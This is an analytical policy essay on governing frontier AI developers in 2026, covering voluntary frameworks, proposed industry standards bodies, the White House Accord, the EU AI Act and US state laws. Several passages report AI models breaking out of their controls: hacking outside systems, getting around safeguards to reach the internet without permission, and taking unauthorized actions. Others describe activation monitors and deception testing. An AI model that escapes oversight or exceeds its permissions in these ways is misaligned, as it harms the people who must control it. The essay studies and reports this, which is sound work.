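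Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. No legislature could have written such a rule in a few weeks, and a regulator would have needed OpenAI's engineers to explain what was feasible. Amodei has complained that AI can change radically in the several years Congress may take to act.

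OpenAI also stopped some of its work. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and the company had never before paused development over safety. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise six months earlier. OpenAI's pause was only partial, since it continued smaller training runs, but it shows that a company can keep a voluntary promise to stop even when doing so delays its work.

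The same episode shows the limits of inside knowledge. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company knew of the danger, and nobody outside had the authority to make the executives heed the warnings.

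### Who holds a company to its own standards

A company that writes its own rules is still under pressure to be careful. Courts can make it pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Customers can buy elsewhere, and staff can leave or speak out. None of these pressures requires a regulator to decide in advance what counts as safe development.

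The pressures are weaker for the worst risks. Courts mostly act after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Staff have spoken out in large numbers, but they did not think their own pressure would be enough. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' statement that now has 1,386 signatories, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and addresses its request to the US government rather than to the employees' companies.

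### Self-policing as government policy

The Trump administration has made self-regulation its main answer to the safety failures of 2026. When the companies signed the White House Accord, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start".

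Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses and are known for slow service. The complaint has some force, because a licensing office holds up careful companies along with careless ones, and a few months is a long delay in AI. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

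Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the administration intervened twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. Companies that regulate themselves may behave better when the government is willing to intervene than they would without supervision, so their restraint in 2026 doesn't clearly show that self-regulation works on its own.

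The companies do not ask for full discretion over their standards. Axios found that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced models. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### How a race to the top works

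Amodei has the most developed account of how voluntary standards could improve without a law. It starts when one company adopts a responsible practice, which he calls X, and some job candidates choose that company because of it. Amodei says he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies "become much more interested in X", almost without fail. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing also helps, because rivals can adopt a safety technique without inventing it, and the public can better judge the risks.

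A change to the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows when this could work. In that game, a company that kept its safeguards while its rival cut them earned 1, and the rival earned 4. Suppose recruits and customers now move toward the more careful company, adding *v* to its earnings and taking *v* from its rival's. The company that keeps its safeguards then earns 1 + *v*, and the rival that cuts them earns 4 − *v*. If both companies make the same choice, the payoffs don't change, and each earns 3 for keeping its safeguards or 2 for cutting them.

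If *v* is greater than 1, keeping is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both keep. Neither collects the reward, because neither stands out, but each would risk losing staff and customers if it cut. If *v* is less than 1, both still cut. A practice therefore spreads this way only if recruits and customers can see it, and only if winning them is worth more than what the company gives up by following it. Publishing a safety framework could easily meet both conditions. A practice that puts a company months behind is much less likely to, since many recruits and customers also want to be with the company that has the best model.

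Amodei concedes that his strategy, which works best for a company at the frontier, also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so rivals who copy them do not become safe, while everyone moves faster toward superintelligence. He adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise one of its practices whether or not they care about it, which could mislead companies that hear the praise.

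Amodei does not offer the race to the top as a substitute for binding law. He sets out principles for legislation in the same essay, and rejects the view that liability alone is enough.

### What rivals have copied

Amodei's main example is safety frameworks. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that after Anthropic published the first one, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. That is roughly true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta published its framework in February 2025, seventeen months after Anthropic, and sixteen companies had agreed at the Seoul summit to publish theirs by that month. This joint promise to governments explains the timing of the later frameworks at least as well as competition for staff does.

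System cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, have also become common. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before any company had a safety framework, so Anthropic did not start the practice on its own.

Rivals copied the if-then form of Anthropic's framework, but some copied its substance more closely than others. OpenAI promised to pause at a critical threshold and partly did so in August 2026. Google DeepMind only recommends security levels, and Meta judges danger relative to what rivals' models already make possible.

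Weaker terms may have spread in the same way. If companies watch each other closely enough to copy good practices, they can also copy exceptions. Within about six months of one another, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. The order of events does not prove that they copied these terms from each other, but it does not prove that they copied the frameworks either.

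### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law or for its rivals. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment.

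Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

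Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it became a public company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading cannot show what investors thought of the delay, but the rise gives no sign that they objected to it.

The 42-day delay probably does little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2,”* that the figure comes from the group's own model of AI progress and that the group thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, and the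 later run can use what they learn.

The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model, provided Anthropic keeps to it for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Lifland put the median delay at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two results are not independent, because any error in how the AI Futures Project's model represents AI research would affect both.

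These figures look small by Amodei's own standard. In his first essay on pacing, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei has offered to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe course is to stop the car.

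But Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment. If more than 100 extra people make real progress on those, the postponement could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days of delay. Comparing the two measures also supports letting companies experiment. If Congress had ordered every developer to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks, it would have chosen what looks like the weaker one. Anthropic tried both, and outsiders could begin comparing them within a day.

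### Whether rivals have followed

No rival appears to have matched either measure in the first days after the announcement. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wanted other companies to delay as well, and asked whether any would. OpenAI responded to the same concerns that day with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

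OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that its CEO, Sam Altman, accepted that month that a greater focus on safety would require sacrifices, and said they would be worth making to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

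Anthropic's earlier pause had a similar cause. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traced the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Both companies seem to have paused more because of accidents in their own systems than because of a rival's good example.

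## The case for an industry-run standards body

Anthropic's November measures applied only to Anthropic. In an industry-run standards body, competing developers would commit to common rules, pay for an organization to check compliance, and accept its findings about their own models. Supporters argue that companies can do this before legislatures act, and that a body funded by the industry can hire people who understand the models.

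The point about expertise is hard to dispute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote that the scarcest resource is people who can run scientifically valid tests of frontier models, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Two of the three had been senior AI officials in the US government. The director of the government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July 2026 after only three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

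A common rule also protects a careful company's lead. A company that is three months ahead would lose a third of its lead if it alone waited 30 days for an outside review, but none if its rivals had to wait too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have formed a common body before. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association that promotes safety research, good practice and information sharing. Amazon and Meta joined later.

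The Forum could publish guidance and bring its members' experts together, but it could not require a member to run a test, open its records or hold back a model, and any developer was free to stay out. By October 2025 all six of these companies had safety frameworks that took competitors' models into account, each on terms it had chosen. So even the Forum's own members had no common rule on when they could lower their safeguards.

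### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers pay for it, a federal agency supervises it, and the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong.

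In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that most of the money for the AI body would likely come from the industry too, because the body would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt.

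The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so companies could not train their models to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

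The consequences of failing a test would change over time. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis names no penalty for failing. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. He doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were reliable.

Starting with a voluntary stage makes sense because testing is still unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models become too capable for existing benchmarks, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. A trial period could expose bad tests before anyone has the power to block a product over them.

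The larger gap is that the required test comes just before release, so it can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could also keep using a failed model internally, including for research into the next one. A foreign developer could publish a model's weights without selling anything in the United States.

Under Hassabis's plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put this power at the center of the plan. A slowdown would go beyond minimum safety rules by temporarily limiting development. Hassabis leaves open what would trigger one and whether a company could refuse to take part.

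### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea within weeks. They were already discussing a common body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the body would operate without government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

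Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gave a detailed account of its planned work. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would:

- support testing by third parties before companies deploy their models;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
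- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could be especially useful. Companies have published little, for example, about how they keep their 2023 promise to protect model weights. If the Authority turned that promise into specific controls, a qualified auditor could check them in private and publish only whether the company had passed.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. They had not settled how the two organizations would divide the work.

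The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. In July the White House was considering a proposal modeled on FINRA, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. The Authority is therefore independent of government more because the first plan failed than because the companies wanted independence.

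Nobody has publicly set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Its membership was also undecided. The Authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to fall under the first round. Some people in the industry feared the Authority would become a barrier to entry, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel". A skeptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem.

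No launch appears to have been announced by early December 2026, which slightly weakens the argument from speed. Writing common rules is slow even for three companies that want them, though five months from proposal to launch would still be fast for a new regulator.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord of 29 September covers more companies than the planned Authority. Its six signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed new rules. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the Accord also applies to systems far short of superhuman ability.

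Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
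- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but the Accord created no new legal requirements.

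The Accord's first layer applies during training, which Hassabis's release test does not cover. But the four layers set up supervision while letting each company decide how strict its controls should be. One company could monitor every action its models took and another only a small sample, and both could pass their audits. The regular meetings would have to produce common standards before the Accord fully set a minimum.

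On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the sixth participant. The companies and the task force agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

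The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised only to "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force has no statutory authority to act if a company misses a date, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

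Still, the six companies agreed on a shared timetable within about two months of signing a one-page document. The first deadlines are at the end of December, so it is too early to tell whether the companies can keep to it.

### Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains the most detailed description of what a shared minimum might require. It lists recommendations, each describing a dangerous capability and what any developer whose model has it should be able to show. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

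If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need safeguards that users cannot reliably get around and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model's weights. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, its developer would have to make the same argument about well-funded teams. Security would probably need to be close to SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five security levels.

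Two further recommendations concern AI development. When a company relies heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage its work, it should argue that they will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It could support this argument by limiting the systems' access, reviewing their code, monitoring them and testing whether they tend to deceive. When models can automate or greatly speed up research, the developer should also show that its own people, including its chief executive, cannot misuse them to cause a catastrophe.

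Anthropic asks for arguments instead of a fixed list of controls because it found such lists too rigid. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. This is a strong reason to have a common judge. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a system, standards bodies and auditors could fill this role through voluntary arrangements.

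Common rules could also make security cheaper. Anthropic would base the required level of protection on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of rules, so developers inside the system would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The more companies and countries the rules covered, the fewer potential thieves each developer would have to guard against.

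### What each would put in the floor

| | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority | White House Accord | Anthropic's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The body tests for cyber, biological and other severe dangers, and for deception, up to 30 days before release | Support for third-party tests before deployment; the planners have not decided whether it will run its own | Each company monitors its own models during training and deployment | Each developer argues that its model will not make a catastrophe much more likely; no fixed tests |
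| Security | Encourages strong cybersecurity and vetting of key staff | Would build on companies' existing promises; no level announced | Controls against models hacking or entering other systems | From basic protection against theft up to about RAND SL4, plus protection against insiders |
| Audit | Promotes outside auditors who help with tests | Sets auditors' qualifications | Each company hires an outside auditor and has a board committee | Third parties judge the developer's argument |
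| Incident reporting | Developers work with the body on critical flaws found after release | Common reporting rules | Auditors and internal teams report to the company's own board | No specific rule |
| Power to stop a release | None at first; later, a model must pass before US deployment | None announced | None | No specific power, though a third party could find an argument inadequate |

All four include some outside scrutiny. Axios found the same in July when it compared the regulatory plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. None of the four sets a fixed limit on capability, as OpenAI proposed in November.

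The proposals could fit together. The Authority could use Anthropic's thresholds to decide which dangers matter and could qualify the auditors that the Accord requires, and a body like Hassabis's could eventually block a release. The power to stop a release, in the last row, is the hardest part to supply. Only Hassabis describes a clear way to do it, and his depends on a later step that the industry cannot take by itself.

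### What would give the body force

Even a body that can't impose penalties could do some good. If careful companies are in a stag hunt, cutting their safeguards only because they doubt each other, a trusted inspector could give them the confidence to keep those safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards applies only once it has evidence about those competitors, which the inspector's findings could provide. But the body would have to cover every competitor with a highly capable model, and the planned Authority might begin without Meta.

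If a company would gain by cutting its safeguards even when its rival keeps them, the body needs penalties, and their strength depends on whether a company can leave. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 1 by cutting. Suppose the body detects a cut with probability *q* and imposes a fine *p*, but the company can resign instead of paying and lose *m*, the value of its membership. The expected penalty is then *q* times the smaller of *p* and *m*. If the body catches half of all violations, membership must be worth more than 2 to deter cutting, however large the fine is. That is more than two-thirds of the 3 that a company in that game earns when both companies are careful.

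Membership could become that valuable without a law if large customers, insurers and government buyers insisted on certified models. Hassabis suggests that being recognized as a frontier developer would carry "significant prestige", but that seems too weak a reward to keep a company in the body when it is about to lose its lead. Compulsory membership is more reliable. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, so it can't escape a fine by resigning, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could go on selling its models.

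A small body would also find it hard to punish its founders. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split the Authority's budget equally, expelling one would cut its income by a third. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for writing the standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. Under Hassabis's plan, by contrast, one mostly industry-funded organization would write the tests and help run them.

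Independent directors would help if they had enough votes. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, though Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that public members' interests can shift over time. Hassabis would include independent experts on the board but doesn't say they would be a majority.

Finding suitable people may be difficult, because few people know frontier AI well and have no ties to the companies, their investors or the government. According to 李, the Authority's planners had considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for its leadership. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. The companies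 had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a White House AI adviser until June and before that a partner at the investment firm a16z.

The body would also need guaranteed access to models. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently decide, release by release, what outside evaluators may see, and require them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Member companies could sign a contract giving the standards body standing access, but a company could end that contract by leaving. An inspector who fears losing access also has a reason to go easy on the company.

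Government backing would help with each of these problems. A law could make membership compulsory, fix the companies' fees so none could threaten to withhold money, and guarantee access. The government would also have to be involved for security reasons. A body that examined every leading company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. But close ties to Washington would have a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry funds.

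The companies' leaders disagree about how much power the government should have. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and make them binding once they work. His approach would produce tests and trained inspectors sooner, but during the voluntary stage a company that failed a review could still release its model.

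## The case for binding national law

An industry body binds only the companies that join it. Supporters of binding law argue that this leaves out the company that matters most, the one least willing to follow rules. Amodei made this argument in his November 2026 essay, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals took every precaution, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger everyone.

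### How a law changes the calculation

In the two-company game, a rule that bound only one company left it earning 1 while its rival earned 4. A law that binds both removes the rival's advantage. It also helps companies that would be careful if they trusted each other to be careful too, because each knows that the other faces the same penalty for breaking it.

A law is also harder to escape. A member of a voluntary body can resign instead of paying a fine, whereas a company can escape a national law only by giving up sales in that country. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

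Finally, a law still binds a company after its leadership changes. A new chief executive, board or group of shareholders can rewrite the company's safety framework, but not its legal duties. Legislatures can weaken laws too. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying some of the AI Act's other rules by up to 16 months. But a legislature has to weaken a law in public, and the change applies to every company at once, so none gains an edge over the others.

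### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the most demanding rules now in force for frontier developers. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. *Article 51* presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it judges the model equally capable.

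*Article 55* gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing it;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

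These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

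A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties and must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that such a company can expect more requests for information than signatories get. Meta could stay out of the Standards Authority that its rivals are planning, but it can't avoid the Act while it offers its most capable models in Europe.

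The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three increasingly strong powers. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require changes. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the developer can be required to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

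The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, supplies misleading information or denies access to a model. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

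Even so, the fine alone might not deter a company in a close race. If the Commission caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be 1.5 percent of a year's turnover. A company that expected to gain 2 percent of turnover by skipping a safeguard would still profit. Losing access to the European market is a bigger threat. A company that earned 20 percent of its turnover there would lose all of that revenue during a one-year ban.

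### Three American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own. In a joint statement, Bores and the other legislators behind these laws called them "the three strongest state-level frontier AI safety laws."

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

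Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify.

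New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The revised act drops the ban and cuts the fines by 90%, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

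In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315 and the other two laws as transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass all three.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Developers of about the same size as in California |
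| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and critical incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Who enforces | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
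| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that California's main duties cover, and 0.005 percent for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for the larger developer would be $600 million.

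### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

SB 53 requires a developer to have danger thresholds and describe its safeguards, but it doesn't specify where to set the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. A company breaks the law if its conduct falls short of its published framework, but it can comply by either improving its conduct or lowering its promises. It doesn't need anyone's permission to make a material change to the framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

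SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Anthropic published the new policy and explained its reasons at length, which is all the law requires of a company that changes its framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for complying with such laws, which Nathan Calvin criticized for not binding the company's internal use of models. A developer can therefore leave its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

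A law of this kind can even discourage ambitious promises. If two companies have equally good safeguards, but one promises exactly what it does while the other promises more and occasionally falls short, only the second risks a fine, and its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

Such laws still make it risky for a company to quietly ignore its framework or lie about it, and they help rivals and legislators learn when a policy has changed. That information could be enough to keep careful companies from lowering their standards in a stag hunt, but it changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies can weaken their frameworks openly and lawfully.

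The AI Act goes further because its duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company has promised. If a signatory of the Code rewrote its framework to permit something reckless, the Commission could still find that it had broken Article 55. But the Code requires each signatory to write its own framework and justify the level of risk it accepts, so the strictness of the European minimum will depend on how often the AI Office rejects those justifications.

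### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had favored transparency laws because he thought it was too early for anything stricter. He explained in June 2026 that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a better law later.

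By June he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If they found that any of these risks was unacceptable, the government could block the model's deployment. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report incidents promptly.

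Axios noted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that this would have gone far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also works differently from a fine, which comes after a violation and only if someone detects it. When a model must pass a test before release, every model gets checked, and a company that cuts a safeguard earns nothing from the model unless it still passes. However, the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the test.

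In November Amodei extended the proposal to models that the public never sees. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. This would close the main gap in Hassabis's plan, which requires a test just before release. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

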